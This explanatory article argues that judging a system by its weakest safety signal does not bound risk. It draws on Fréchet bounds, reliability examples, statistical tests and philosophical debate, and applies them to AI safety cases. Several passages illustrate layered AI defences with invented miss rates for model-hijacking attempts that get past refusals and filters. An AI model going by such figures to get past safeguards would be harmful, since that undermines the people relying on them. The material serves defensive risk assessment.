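# When taking the weakest of several safety justifications fails to bound risk

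## What it means to take the weakest safety signal

Taking the weakest safety signal means judging a system's safety by the weakest of several reasons for thinking it safe. A safety signal is any score, test result, review or argument offered as such a reason, such as the tread depth of a tyre, a surveyor's report on a house, or a finding that an AI model refuses to help with a poison recipe. There are usually several signals, and they seldom agree. The decision-maker can average them, argue about their weights, or let the weakest one settle the matter. Engineers, security teams and AI developers often choose the last option because they assume a system must be at least as safe as the weakest reason for trusting it, which is true in only some arrangements.

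### Checks, safety cases and layers

A check is a safety signal that passes or fails a particular case. An airport metal detector is a check, and its cases are the passengers. A miss is an unsafe case that passes, such as a passenger who carries a knife through without setting off the detector. A false alarm is a safe case that fails, such as a passenger whose belt buckle sets it off. A guard who turns up the sensitivity will catch more knives but also cause more false alarms. The miss rate is the share of unsafe cases that pass, so a detector that lets through one knife in ten has a miss rate of 10% even if only one passenger in a million carries a knife.

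Many reasons for trusting a system are broader than a verdict on one case. A justification, which safety engineers also call a leg, is one line of argument and evidence for a safety claim. The owner of a footbridge might cite load tests as one justification and the designer's stress calculations as another. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for a fairground ride would include the claim that the ride is safe for children above a certain height, the inspection records, and the reasoning that connects the two. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds a fourth component, the defeater, a source of doubt about some part of the claim, such as a weld that no inspector could see. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates safety cases to 1965, when the UK nuclear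 industry formally adopted them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks for advanced AI.

Assessors sometimes assign numbers to these arguments. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) defines confidence in a claim as the assessor's own probability that the claim is true, and doubt as one minus that probability. An inspector who is 95% sure that the ride's brakes will hold has 5% doubt.

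Defence in depth is the practice of putting several protections between a hazard and the people it could harm, so that they stay safe even if some of the protections fail. For example, a swimming pool might have a fence, a locked gate and a lifeguard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that combines a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and content monitors. Safety engineers often picture the protections as slices of Swiss cheese, with holes where each one fails, so that an accident happens only if the holes line up.

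Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the arithmetic behind the practice. A single technique that fails with probability 1% leaves a 1% risk. Ten techniques that each fail with probability 10% leave a risk of one in ten billion, provided that harm requires all ten to fail and that the failures are independent. Independence means that one technique's failure does not change the probability that another fails, and only then can we multiply the separate probabilities. If all ten techniques always fail together, the risk is 10%, the same as with just one of them.

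### Two forms of one rule

The minimum rule rates the whole by its lowest safety score or by its least trusted justification. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, uses this rule for its star ratings. Each car earns up to 100 points in each of four stages: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) calls the method the "worst score principle". Once the scheme's transitional thresholds expire, five stars will require 80 points in every stage and four stars will require 70. A car with 95, 90 and 88 points in the first three stages and 74 in post-crash safety will then get four stars, although its average is nearly 87.

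Air quality reports work the same way. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a city's daily Air Quality Index is the index value of its worst pollutant. AI evaluators also use this rule, sometimes in a weaker form. The dashboard in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) has a worst-case setting that scores each test item by the model's lowest result across several conditions, then averages those scores over a group of items. This prevents a good result from offsetting a bad one on the same item, but good results on other items can still raise the average.

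The all-must-pass rule accepts a case only if it passes every check. Zabolotnii (2026) proposes this rule in *Trust Is Not a Score* for AI agents that take consequential actions. For example, an agent that prepares a medication order may release it only if the order passes every mandatory check. An out-of-date medication list blocks the order however well the agent scores elsewhere, and a check that nobody has evaluated counts as a failure.

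These are one rule in two notations. Let s₁, …, sₙ be the scores and t a threshold. Then

min(s₁, …, sₙ) ≥ t exactly when s₁ ≥ t, s₂ ≥ t, …, and sₙ ≥ t.

Every score reaches t exactly when the smallest does, since no score is lower than the smallest. If the scores have separate thresholds t₁, …, tₙ, they all pass exactly when the smallest margin (score minus threshold) is at least zero. Euro NCAP's transitional thresholds for five stars in 2026 are 60, 70, 80 and 80. A car with 65, 72, 83 and 81 points has margins of 5, 2, 3 and 1. Its smallest margin is 1, so it qualifies on points.

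One official rating uses both notations at once. For cryptographic modules, the devices and programs that encrypt data, NIST's *CMVP FIPS 140-2 Standards and Documents* defines the overall rating as the minimum of the ratings in the areas that have levels, together with fulfilment of all the requirements in the other areas. (FIPS 140-2 has since given way to a successor, which NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards* describes and which keeps four levels in each of 11 areas.)

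Under the all-must-pass rule, an unsafe case gets through only when every check passes it. These cases form the joint miss set, and their share of all unsafe cases is the joint miss rate. An extra check can shrink this set but never enlarge it. False alarms can only increase or stay the same, because a single mistaken rejection stops a safe case. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, illustrate both effects with invented but plausible figures. A model refuses 60% of direct attempts to hijack it, an input filter stops 70% and an output filter stops 50%. If their failures are independent, 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%, of attempts get past all three, compared with 40% for the model alone. The two filters also wrongly block 4.9% of legitimate requests.

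### Redundant justifications and jointly necessary claims

Justifications are redundant when any one of them would be enough, so harm can occur only if all of them fail. A tank with three relief valves, each able to vent the full pressure, bursts only if all three stick shut. Jointly necessary claims must all be true for the system to be safe. An engine's cooling loop needs its pump, hose and radiator, and the engine overheats if any one of them fails.

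If the three parts in each arrangement fail independently, with probabilities of 10%, 5% and 2%, the risk for the relief valves is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001, or 0.01%. The loop works only when the pump, the hose and the radiator all work, which has probability 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.838, so its risk is 16.2%. The minimum rule gives 10% in both cases because it uses only the failure probability of the least reliable part.

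A bound on a risk is a number that the true risk cannot exceed if the stated assumptions hold, whereas the true risk can exceed an estimate. For the valves, 10% is a bound, though a loose one, since it is a thousand times the risk under independence. It is not a bound for the cooling loop, where the risk is 16.2%. Without assuming independence, the three figures determine only a range for the risk in each arrangement. The ends of that range are called Fréchet bounds.

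The same distinction applies to safety arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby combine three claims that an assessor holds with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence. If all three claims are needed and nothing is known about how they depend on each other, confidence in the whole may be as low as 55%. If all three are needed and they are independent, it is 61.2%. If they are diverse lines of support with independent doubts, it is 99.7%. The minimum rule would give 80%, which is too high in the first two cases and far too low in the third.

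Failures that tend to coincide lower the risk of a chain, where every step must succeed, but raise the risk of a redundant system, where one success is enough. Li (2026) proves this in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, which studies an AI agent that first classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. The agent is a chain because if the first step labels an attack as harmless, the second cannot correct the error. When failures fall on the same cases, fewer cases contain any failure, so a chain fails less often, but more cases contain only failures, so a redundant system fails more often.

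When several checks look for the same hazard, one rejection is enough to stop an unsafe case even if the others miss it, so "all must pass" does not mean "all are needed". When each check looks for a different hazard, all of them have to work, because none can catch what another misses. The brake test at a garage cannot make up for a careless headlight test. In Darapaneni and colleagues' analysis, a request for documents that the user has no right to see gets past the model and both filters every time. Only access control at the document stops it, so the system has one layer of defence against that attack, even though its diagram shows more.

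Within the first three stages, Euro NCAP lets a car use up to five surplus points from one stage to make up a shortfall in a neighbouring one. Its main reason was mathematical stability, since under a strict minimum a single point in one stage can lower a car's rating by a star. Another reason was that technologies in neighbouring stages can address similar crashes.

### Why the rule appeals, and where it fails

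The rule is usually more cautious than a weighted total. Zabolotnii cites a software vendor's introductory example that quarantines a message when a weighted sum of three risk probabilities reaches 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be an attempt to obtain someone's password, with no other warning sign, scores 0.38 and goes through. In Zabolotnii's own test on constructed cases of AI coding agents, a weighted total with example settings let through 56 of the 63 faults that called for a block. After tuning with hindsight, it matched the all-must-pass rule on every case. Zabolotnii shows that when warning signs are yes-or-no and each sometimes appears alone, the two methods agree on every case only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. Any one warning is then enough to refuse, so the weighted total has become the all-must-pass rule.

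The rule is also attractive because it doesn't require a model of how failures depend on each other. An assessor can take the minimum once the scores are on a common scale, whereas multiplying probabilities requires knowing how failures occur together, which is usually the hardest thing to measure. The result is also easy to audit. A NIST certificate lists the individual ratings beside the overall one, so any buyer can see which area determined the module's overall rating. The US air quality rules list "simple to create and understand" first among the index's advantages.

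Taking the lowest score does not turn it into a probability. A Euro NCAP score of 80 points does not correspond to any stated chance of injury, so the minimum of several such scores can rank cars but cannot bound their risk. NIST warns buyers that the rating in one area may matter more than the overall rating, depending on where they will use the module. The rule also cannot account for a check that nobody built. Zabolotnii's all-must-pass rule let through 35 of 79 faults on a further 124 cases, which another vendor's AI model wrote without seeing the gates.

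Even when every justification has a real failure probability, the rule can mislead in four ways. When every claim is needed, the failure risks add up, and the total can exceed the largest single figure, as 16.2% exceeds 10%. When redundant checks miss the same cases, the extra checks add little protection, and a risk calculated as 0.01% by assuming independence may be as high as 2%. When the justifications rely on one judge, specification or instrument, a single error there can make all their figures too low, including the highest. And when someone selects inputs because they pass every check, miss rates from ordinary cases no longer apply, because the search favours inputs that all the checks miss.

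## What can be guaranteed when nothing is known about dependence

An engineer who knows how often each of three relief valves sticks still does not know how often all three stick at once. Suppose a tank bursts only if all three stick. If the valves stick on 10%, 5% and 2% of the occasions when the pressure gets too high, the tank will burst on between 0% and 2% of those occasions, however the failures depend on each other. The logician George Boole knew at least one limit of this kind in 1854. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) credits Maurice Fréchet with proving in 1935 that nobody can set tighter limits from the separate probabilities alone.

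### The bounds as overlapping strips

Suppose the pressure gets too high on 1,000 occasions. Valve A sticks on 100 of them, valve B on 50 and valve C on 20. If we line up the occasions in a row and draw a strip for each valve above those on which it sticks, the three figures fix the length of each strip but not its position. Salako (2025), in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, uses stacks of strips like these to prove the bounds and extend them.

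The tank bursts on the occasions that all three strips cover. C's strip covers only 20 occasions, so the tank bursts on at most 20, or 2%. The risk is exactly 2% if C sticks only when B does, and B only when A does. It is zero if, for instance, B and C never stick on the same occasion.

The cooling loop, whose three parts fail with the same probabilities, fails on every occasion covered by at least one strip. The longest strip covers 100 occasions, so the risk is at least 10%. The strips cover the most occasions, 170, when none of them overlap, so the risk is at most 17%.

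For failure probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the general bounds are

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all fail) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one fails) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ).

The valves illustrate everything except the lower limit on P(all fail), which matters only when failures are common. If one filter misses 60% of attacks and another misses 70%, at least 30% of attacks get past both, because 600 and 700 misses out of 1,000 attacks must overlap by at least 300. Wallmann and Kleiter, in *Degradation in Probability Logic*, connect the two lines of formulas by negation, and the same step gives this limit for any number of parts. All the parts fail unless at least one works. The chance that at least one works is at most the sum of each part's chance of working, (1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ), and subtracting that sum from one gives the lower limit. For the valves the result is negative,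 so the limit is zero.

The minimum rule's 10% is therefore a needlessly high upper bound for the valves, since the most reliable valve already limits the risk to 2%. For the cooling loop, 10% is only a lower bound, so an engineer who reports it as the loop's risk is reporting the best case.

Darapaneni and colleagues estimated that 6% of hijacking attempts get past a model and two filters, assuming that the three fail independently. Without that assumption, the share could be anywhere from zero to 30%, which is the miss rate of the input filter alone.

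Some systems fall between the two arrangements. Suppose the tank needs two of its three valves, so that it bursts when at least two stick. Salako's formula for "at least k out of n" events gives an upper limit of 7% here. In the picture, B's and C's strips lie end to end beneath A's, so 50 + 20 occasions fall under two strips. If the valves were independent, the risk would be about 0.8%. Since 7% is not one of the three original figures, picking one of them cannot give the tightest bound.

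### A system with both structures

Most real systems contain backups as well as parts that have no backup. Ferson and colleagues work through the example of a pump that compresses air into a tank. The tank ruptures if any of the following happens:

- The tank itself is too weak for its rated pressure (5 times per million uses).
- The relay that controls the pump motor fails (30 per million).
- The pressure switch fails (100 per million) and the emergency shut-off fails as well.

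The shut-off needs a timer, which fails 100 times per million uses, and a second relay and a start switch, which each fail 30 times per million. If all the failures are independent, the tank ruptures about 35 times per million uses.

The Fréchet bounds, applied one step at a time, give a range instead. The shut-off needs all three of its parts, so it fails between 100 and 160 times per million uses. The pressure switch and the shut-off back each other up, so they fail together between zero and 100 times per million. Adding the motor relay and the tank gives a risk between 30 and 135 per million. Nearly all of the difference from 35 comes from how often the switch and the shut-off fail together. If they fail independently, this happens about once in 60 million uses, but if the same event disables both, it could happen once in 10,000 uses.

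The least reliable parts of this system fail 100 times per million, but the true risk could be 135 per million or 30 per million, so that figure is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The minimum rule therefore guarantees nothing about a mixed system until someone has worked out which parts back each other up.

Ferson and colleagues conclude that analysts should by default assume nothing about dependence, rather than assume independence. Srivastava's (2026) *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, likewise uses the Fréchet bound for the controls around the system unless someone has demonstrated independence. If two controls miss 10% and 20% of failures, the probability that both miss a failure is at most 10%, compared with 2% under independence.

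The main objection to this policy is that the ranges are often too wide to help. A loop that needs 20 parts, each with a 5% failure probability, has a risk between 5% and 100%. Wallmann and Kleiter call this widening "degradation" and show that it affects many kinds of inference as the number of premises grows. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, raise the same problem for chains of AI agents. If four agents each do their step correctly 75% of the time, the guaranteed success rate for the whole chain is zero, the kind of figure they call "right and useless".

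Ferson and colleagues accept that the ranges can be wide, but reply that an analyst needs evidence about dependence to justify a narrower one. A few facts can be enough. In one version of the tank example, the analyst knows how most of the parts are related, including a weak correlation between the pressure switch and the shut-off, but not how the motor relay's failures relate to theirs. The risk then lies between 34.99 and 35.04 per million. The relationship between the switch and its backup was the important one, so an analyst with limited time should study it.

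### Correlation helps one structure and hurts the other

Li's result, that failures which tend to coincide help a chain but hurt a redundant system, is easiest to see with two parts. Suppose a pump fails 10% of the time and a hose 5%. Adding the two figures counts the occasions on which both fail twice, so

P(at least one fails) = 15% − P(both fail).

If a pump and its hose each have a fixed failure rate, any increase in the chance that both fail lowers the chance that at least one fails by the same amount. Suppose the pump fails 10% of the time and the hose 5%. If the failures are independent, both parts fail 0.5% of the time and at least one fails 14.5% of the time. If the hose fails only when the pump does, both fail 5% of the time and at least one fails 10% of the time.

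Bhardwaj and colleagues show that the chance of two agents both failing equals the product of their separate failure chances plus the covariance of the failures, a measure of how far they vary together. When failures are positively correlated, multiplying probabilities therefore understates the reliability of a chain, where every step must succeed, and overstates the reliability of backups, where only one must succeed. An AI reviewer that checks an AI writer is a backup, so multiplying their error rates overstates the protection if they tend to make mistakes on the same tasks.

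For systems with more than two parts, *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application* (Esary, Proschan and Walkup, 1966) uses a condition called association, which is stronger than positive correlation within each pair. Parts are associated if any two quantities that never fall when more parts work, such as the number of working parts and whether the whole system works, have a covariance of zero or more. The chance that all the parts work is then at least the product of their separate chances of working, and the chance that all of them fail is at least the product of their separate chances of failing. Positive correlation within each pair is not enough to guarantee these bounds. Independent parts are also associated, and for them both chances equal these products, the lowest values the bounds allow.

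| What the engineer knows | Risk for the relief valves | Risk for the cooling loop |
|---|---|---|
| Only the three failure probabilities | 0% to 2% | 10% to 17% |
| The failures are associated | 0.01% to 2% | 10% to 16.2% |
| The failures are independent | 0.01% | 16.2% |

Knowing that the dependence is positive lowers the loop's upper limit slightly but doesn't change the valves' upper limit. To show that the valves' risk is well below 2%, the engineer needs evidence that the dependence is weak.

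There are often good reasons to expect positive dependence. Ferson and colleagues mention parts that share a supplier or a repair history, and parts exposed to the same fire. They also describe how negative dependence can arise. If one of two safety systems always responds first to a certain kind of trouble, it wears out sooner, and the pair may fail together less often than independent systems would.

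### A separate test for each requirement

For one kind of error, a product with many safety requirements does not need an extremely strict test for each one, even though the loop's worst-case risk is the sum of its parts' risks. *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980) gives the example of a customer buying upholstery fabric. A 1978 specification from the American Society for Testing and Materials set nine standards for such fabric, including a breaking strength of 50 pounds, resistance to 15,000 cycles of abrasion, and limits on shrinkage and flammability. The fabric is acceptable only if it meets all nine.

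Berger's 1982 rule is to test each standard separately and accept the fabric only if it passes every test. If each test has at most a 5% chance of passing a fabric that does not meet that test's standard, the chance of accepting a fabric that falls short of one or more standards is also at most 5%.

An unacceptable fabric falls short of at least one standard, say the one for flammability. It is accepted only if it passes all nine tests, and it has at most a 5% chance of passing the flammability test. Requiring it to pass the other eight as well cannot raise that chance, however their results depend on the flammability test or on each other. This helps because some of the nine measurements are continuous, others are counts, and several are probably correlated. Berger thought a realistic joint model of them would be very difficult to build.

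Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The unacceptable fabrics form a union because each falls short of at least one standard. The results that lead to acceptance form an intersection because the fabric has to pass every test. Berger thought the method too simple to be new but could not find it in the literature.

The fabric buyer doesn't need a stricter limit than 5% for each test, because a fabric must pass every test and each additional test is another chance to reject a bad one. The stricter limits familiar from multiple testing are needed when any single success counts, as when a researcher runs nine tests and announces whichever succeed, because every added test could then produce a false success.

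The hardest bad fabric to catch just misses one standard and easily meets the others, so only one test is likely to reject it. If the tests had error limits of 5%, 3% and 1%, the overall limit would be 5%, since a fabric could fail only the standard with the weakest test. This is the best case for judging by the weakest signal, because the weakest test's limit is exactly the overall bound. But when several tests look for the same defect, a bad product has to pass all of them to be accepted, so the bound is the lowest error rate.

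The rule works against the producer. If a good fabric has a 5% chance of failing each of nine tests, the buyer may turn away as much as 45% of good fabric, by the same addition as for the cooling loop. Berger uses an earlier theorem by Erich Lehmann to show that, under some fairly restrictive conditions, any other rule that keeps to the 5% limit and never rejects a fabric because its measurements improved will turn away at least as much good fabric.

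### A low error rate does not mean that most passes are safe

The 5% in an intersection-union test limits the chance that an unsafe product passes. A customer usually wants to know how likely it is that a product is unsafe once it has passed, which also depends on what fraction of the products tested are unsafe.

Suppose a laboratory tests AI systems against three safety requirements, and unsafe systems pass all three tests 5% of the time. Safe systems pass each test 90% of the time, so if the results are independent, they pass all three 73% of the time. If 300 of 1,000 submissions are unsafe, about 15 unsafe systems and 510 safe ones pass, so 2.9% of the systems that pass are unsafe. With the same pass rates but 900 unsafe submissions, about 45 unsafe systems and 73 safe ones pass, so about 38% of the systems that pass are unsafe.

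In symbols, let u be the share of submissions that are unsafe, m the share of unsafe systems that pass, and s the share of safe systems that pass. Then

P(unsafe, given a pass) = um / (um + (1 − u)s).

The 73% figure assumes that the tests are independent, but dropping that assumption hardly changes the share of passing systems that are unsafe. By the Fréchet bounds, safe systems pass all three tests between 70% and 90% of the time, so the unsafe share is between 2.3% and 3.0% in the first case and between 33% and 39% in the second. Wallmann and Kleiter use the same approach to bound the probability of any hypothesis when nobody knows how the pieces of evidence depend on each other. In this example, the laboratory would learn far more by finding out where its submissions come from than by studying how its tests are correlated.

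A high proportion of good systems can also make a poor test look reliable. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a software testing process, with invented probabilities, that passes 33% of incorrect systems. Even so, 99.5% of the systems that pass are correct, mainly because 98.5% were correct before testing. If only half had been correct and the pass rates were the same, a quarter of the systems that passed would be incorrect.

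The difference also matters when an assessor uses test results in a larger argument. Three tests with 5% limits limit the chance of passing an unsafe system to 5%. But an assessor who has 5% doubt about each of the three requirements may have up to 15% doubt that the system meets them all, just as the separate risks of a pump, a hose and a radiator can add up.

### What the bounds take for granted

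The bounds need no assumption about dependence, but they do rest on four other premises:

- The separate failure probabilities are correct, or at least not too low.
- They are unconditional. If all three valve figures assume that the same pressure gauge was accurate, the 2% limit assumes it too, and the risk of a faulty gauge comes on top.
- They come from the same kinds of cases that the system will meet in use. Bhardwaj and colleagues attach a scope to each of their guarantees, which lapses if the mix of tasks, the model versions or the arrangement of the agents changes. The figures may also stop applying if someone searches for inputs that pass.
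- The engineer has the structure right. The 2% limit assumes that any one valve can vent the full pressure, and Berger's 5% assumes that the list of requirements covers every way in which the product could be unacceptable.

The first premise is harder to meet than it looks, because the lowest of several estimates is often low by luck. Suppose three valves each stick 5% of the time, and an engineer tries each of them 20 times. Each valve has a 36% chance of never sticking in its trials. If the trials are independent, there is a 74% chance that at least one valve never sticks. When that happens, an engineer who uses the lowest observed rate as the bound will report zero risk. The engineer should instead use an upper confidence limit for each valve, and set the limits high enough that all three are likely to hold together.

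This gives the weakest figure one advantage for redundant parts. The 2% limit on the tank's risk depends on the figure for valve C, so it is no longer guaranteed if C really sticks 8% of the time. The 10% limit holds as long as at least one of the three valves sticks no more than 10% of the time. An engineer who distrusts the individual figures can quote 10%, which gives up some precision for a limit that is more likely to be true.

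## Safety arguments in which every claim is needed

A ferry is fit to sail only if its hull is sound, its engine works and its crew knows the evacuation drill. If an inspector is 95% sure of the hull, 90% sure of the engine and 85% sure of the crew, the probability that all three claims are true is at most 85% and usually lower. Some philosophers would nevertheless put the strength of the case for sailing at 85%, because they hold that an argument is as strong as its weakest claim and deny that this strength is a probability.

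### The weakest-link principle

Logicians name the rule after Theophrastus, Aristotle's successor, who held that a conclusion takes its status from the weaker of its premises. Nicholas Rescher's *Plausible Reasoning* (1976) uses a version of it in a theory for combining claims from sources of unequal reliability. In that theory, a conclusion that follows from several compatible claims is at least as plausible as the least plausible of them. If a navigator uses an official chart and a fisherman's tip to infer that a channel is safe, that conclusion is at least as plausible as the tip.

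Under Rescher's rule, a conclusion is at least as strong as its weakest premise. When the conclusion is simply that all the premises are true, probability theory implies that it can be no stronger than the weakest premise. Anyone who accepts both limits has to say that the premises taken together are exactly as strong as the weakest.

*Intrinsic Argument Strength in Structured Argumentation* (2021) distinguishes "Weakest Link", under which an argument is exactly as strong as its weakest premise or inference rule, from "Weakest-Link Limiting", under which it is no stronger than that. Multiplying probabilities satisfies only the second. Assuming the first does less harm when the only task is to rank arguments, because ranking does not require estimating how likely anything is. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018), for example, uses a weakest-link principle to decide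 which of two arguments is preferable.

### Pollock's case for the minimum

The philosopher John Pollock gave the fullest defence of the equality. Pollock spent three decades on defeasible reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion, and built a computer program called OSCAR that reasons in this way. A belief's degree of justification, in this theory, measures how well the reasoner's arguments support it. Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, argues as follows:

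1. Deduction takes a reasoner from justified premises to a justified conclusion.
2. If degrees of justification worked like probabilities, a long list of premises would ruin a deduction. A hundred independent premises with a probability of 99% each have only a 37% chance of all being true.
3. People rely on such deductions all the time. An engineer will happily calculate the size of a bridge girder from a hundred separate measurements.
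4. So degrees of justification do not work like probabilities, and extra premises do not in themselves weaken a conclusion.
5. A deductive argument is therefore as strong as its least justified premise.

Many everyday inferences are not deductive, so they can be wrong even when their premises are true, as when someone sees real smoke and infers a fire. Pollock turns such an inference into a premise of its own, "if there is smoke, there is a fire", which is as strong as the reason behind it. The rest of the argument is then deductive, so the whole argument is as strong as its weakest premise or uncertain step.

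Pollock's last paper on the subject, *Defeasible Reasoning and Degrees of Justification* (Pollock, 2010), adds two arguments against treating justification as probability. One is that every mathematical truth has probability 1, so if justification were probability, mathematicians would have been fully justified in believing Fermat's last theorem for centuries before Andrew Wiles proved it.

Pollock's other argument is about speed. He thinks that a background process works out people's degrees of justification without deliberation, much as the visual system turns light into a picture, and that this process has to be quick. Multiplying is correct only for independent claims, so the process would first have to check for independence, which taking the minimum does not require. For instance, it should not count "P and P" as weaker than P, or treat "P and Q" and "Q and P" as separate claims. To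 catch every such repetition, it would need to detect whenever two claims are logically equivalent, and Church's theorem shows that no algorithm can do this for all of first-order logic.

Adding up the doubts about each claim is as quick as taking the minimum, though. It requires no check for independence and never gives a conjunction more confidence than it deserves. It would count the same doubt twice in "P and P", which is a serious defect in a theory of belief but tolerable in a safety assessment.

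### Why Pollock also rejects accrual

Accrual is the idea that two arguments for a conclusion can justify it more strongly together than either does alone. Most people find this obvious. If Brown says that the president of Fredonia has been assassinated, and then Smith says so too, the news seems more certain.

Pollock replies that whether the second report helps depends on how often a claim is true when two people both assert it. That figure is higher than for one speaker in a community where people speak independently, but lower where they back each other up only when they are lying. Two known pranksters who both report rain in Tucson in June may deserve less trust than either would alone. A reasoner who gives the conclusion more weight because there are two reports is therefore using a third argument, based on the joint probability, and needs evidence for that probability. Without that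 evidence, Pollock gives the conclusion the strength of the best single argument.

Pollock describes the hardest case for this view. A patient's symptoms make lactose intolerance 60% likely. A positive result on one test would raise this to 70%, and a positive result on a different test would raise it to 75%, but nobody has studied patients who test positive on both. Most people would still expect the probability to be above 75% if both tests were positive. Pollock agrees that they would expect this but says they have no reason to.

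For redundant justifications, such as testing a program and formally proving it correct, this amounts to following Ferson and colleagues' advice to assume nothing about dependence without evidence.

If we read the strengths as probabilities, Pollock's two rules are both exactly right when the claims overlap as much as possible, so that the less likely ones are true only when the more likely ones are. By the Fréchet bounds, that is the worst case for redundant justifications and the best case for jointly necessary claims. An assessor who follows both rules will therefore be strict about redundant justifications but lenient about arguments in which every claim is needed.

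### A hundred premises at 99%

The main objection to the weakest-link principle uses the same figures as Pollock's argument for it. If a hundred premises each have 99% confidence, the minimum is 99%, as it would be for a million. But if the hundred premises are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one is false. If nothing is known about how they depend on each other, the confidence that all of them are true could be anywhere from zero to 99%.

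The bridge girder example does not really support Pollock's argument. An engineer who needed all hundred measurements to be right would have a 63% chance of getting the girder wrong, which no competent engineer would accept. Engineers add safety margins so that a few errors do no harm. If the margin can absorb any three wrong measurements, and the errors are independent, the girder has about a 98% chance of being adequate. The practice Pollock describes is reasonable because the design does not need every premise to be true.

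Verheij, in *Arguments and Their Strength*, answers Pollock's other points from within probability theory. Verheij distinguishes what an ideal reasoner would be justified in believing about Fermat's theorem from what mathematicians had justified before Wiles proved it. Verheij accepts that reasoners cannot always join two supported conclusions. If one witness accuses one suspect of a crime and a second witness accuses another, each accusation has some support, but the two together may have none. Verheij also points out that the minimum is a valid upper limit in probability theory, and that Pollock went beyond this to make the calculation quick.

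In *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) make a more general case for probability, arguing that Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence, can explain why arguments of the same form differ in strength. One of their examples is close to a safety claim: "Drug A is not toxic because no toxic effects were observed." They say this can be a good argument, depending on how well the test detects toxic drugs and how likely it was before the test that the drug was toxic. Logic textbooks call it an argument from ignorance and list it as a fallacy.

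Suppose half of all candidate drugs are toxic and the test correctly clears 90% of the harmless ones. If it also detects 90% of the toxic ones, a drug with a clean result is 90% likely to be harmless. If it detects only 20% of them, that probability is 53%, barely above the 50% before the test. The stated premise, that no toxic effects appeared, is equally certain in both cases. A weakest-link assessor could record the difference as a weaker inference step, but would need something like Bayes' theorem to decide how much weaker.

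Hahn and Oaksford claim only that their theory of argument strength has explained enough fallacies to be worth pursuing, not that it is complete. They also distinguish a standard for good reasoning from the mental process by which people approximate it. Much of Pollock's case concerns the process, and a mind that has milliseconds to evaluate thousands of beliefs in the background may do well to use the minimum. A safety assessor has weeks and wants to know how likely it is that something in the argument is wrong, and for that purpose the probabilistic objection is decisive.

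### Four reasons for having several subclaims

Safety cases contain long chains of claims, so assessors who use probability soon run into very low numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend two calculations for every step of an argument. One multiplies the confidences in the subclaims, and the other, the sum of doubts, adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from one. In December 2025 they withdrew both as general methods, because the results were always very low and took little account of how the argument worked. The assessor should instead ask why a step has several subclaims, and choose the formula to suit. (Bloomfield and Rushby posted a revised version of the report in March 2026.)

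In a diversity argument, different methods support the same claim. A developer might use both testing and static analysis, which examines a program without running it, to show that the program contains no unreachable code. If the doubts are independent, the assessor multiplies them:

doubt = d₁ × d₂ × … × dₙ.

With 95% confidence from testing and 90% from static analysis, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. Independence matters more when the individual confidences are low. For two subclaims at 49%, the formula gives 74% confidence, but without independence the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

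In a partition argument, each subclaim covers a different part of the problem, such as one hazard or one operating condition. The assessor takes an average, weighted by how much of the total risk belongs to each part:

confidence = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ, where the weights add up to one.

If three parts carry 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, and the assessor's confidence in them is 90%, 95% and 80%, the average confidence weighted by risk is 90.5%.

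In a containment argument, one subclaim removes every doubt that the others remove, so the others add nothing:

confidence = max(c₁, …, cₙ).

Bloomfield and Rushby see little practical use for such arguments, but recommend the formula as a cautious fallback when nobody can show that diverse methods are independent. Pollock reached the same rule by rejecting accrual.

In a cumulative argument, each subclaim builds on the previous ones and all of them have to hold. The assessor multiplies, but uses the confidence in each claim on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

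confidence = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2).

At every step, the assessor also multiplies the result by the confidence in a "side claim", which states the conditions for the step to be valid. In the testing example, the side claim might be that the two methods are adequate and diverse. If the assessor is 90% sure of it, the overall confidence falls from 99.5% to just under 90%. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, even though adding a second method should not weaken the first. The drop occurs because multiplying assumes that the step gives no support at all if the side claim is false. If the only worry is that the two methods might share errors, the assessor can use the containment formula instead and keep the 95%.

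Bloomfield and Rushby compare the formulas on three subclaims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. The table adds the weakest-link figure.

| How the subclaims relate | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown | Sum of doubts | 0.55 |
| All needed, independent | Product | 0.612 |
| All needed, each building on the last | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Weakest link | Minimum | 0.80 |
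| Separate parts with equal weights | Average | 0.85 |
| Separate parts with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 | Weighted average | 0.86 |
| Same claim, complete overlap | Maximum | 0.90 |
| Same claim, independent doubts | Product of doubts | 0.997 |

(Bloomfield and Rushby print 0.865 for the weighted average, but their weights give 0.86.)

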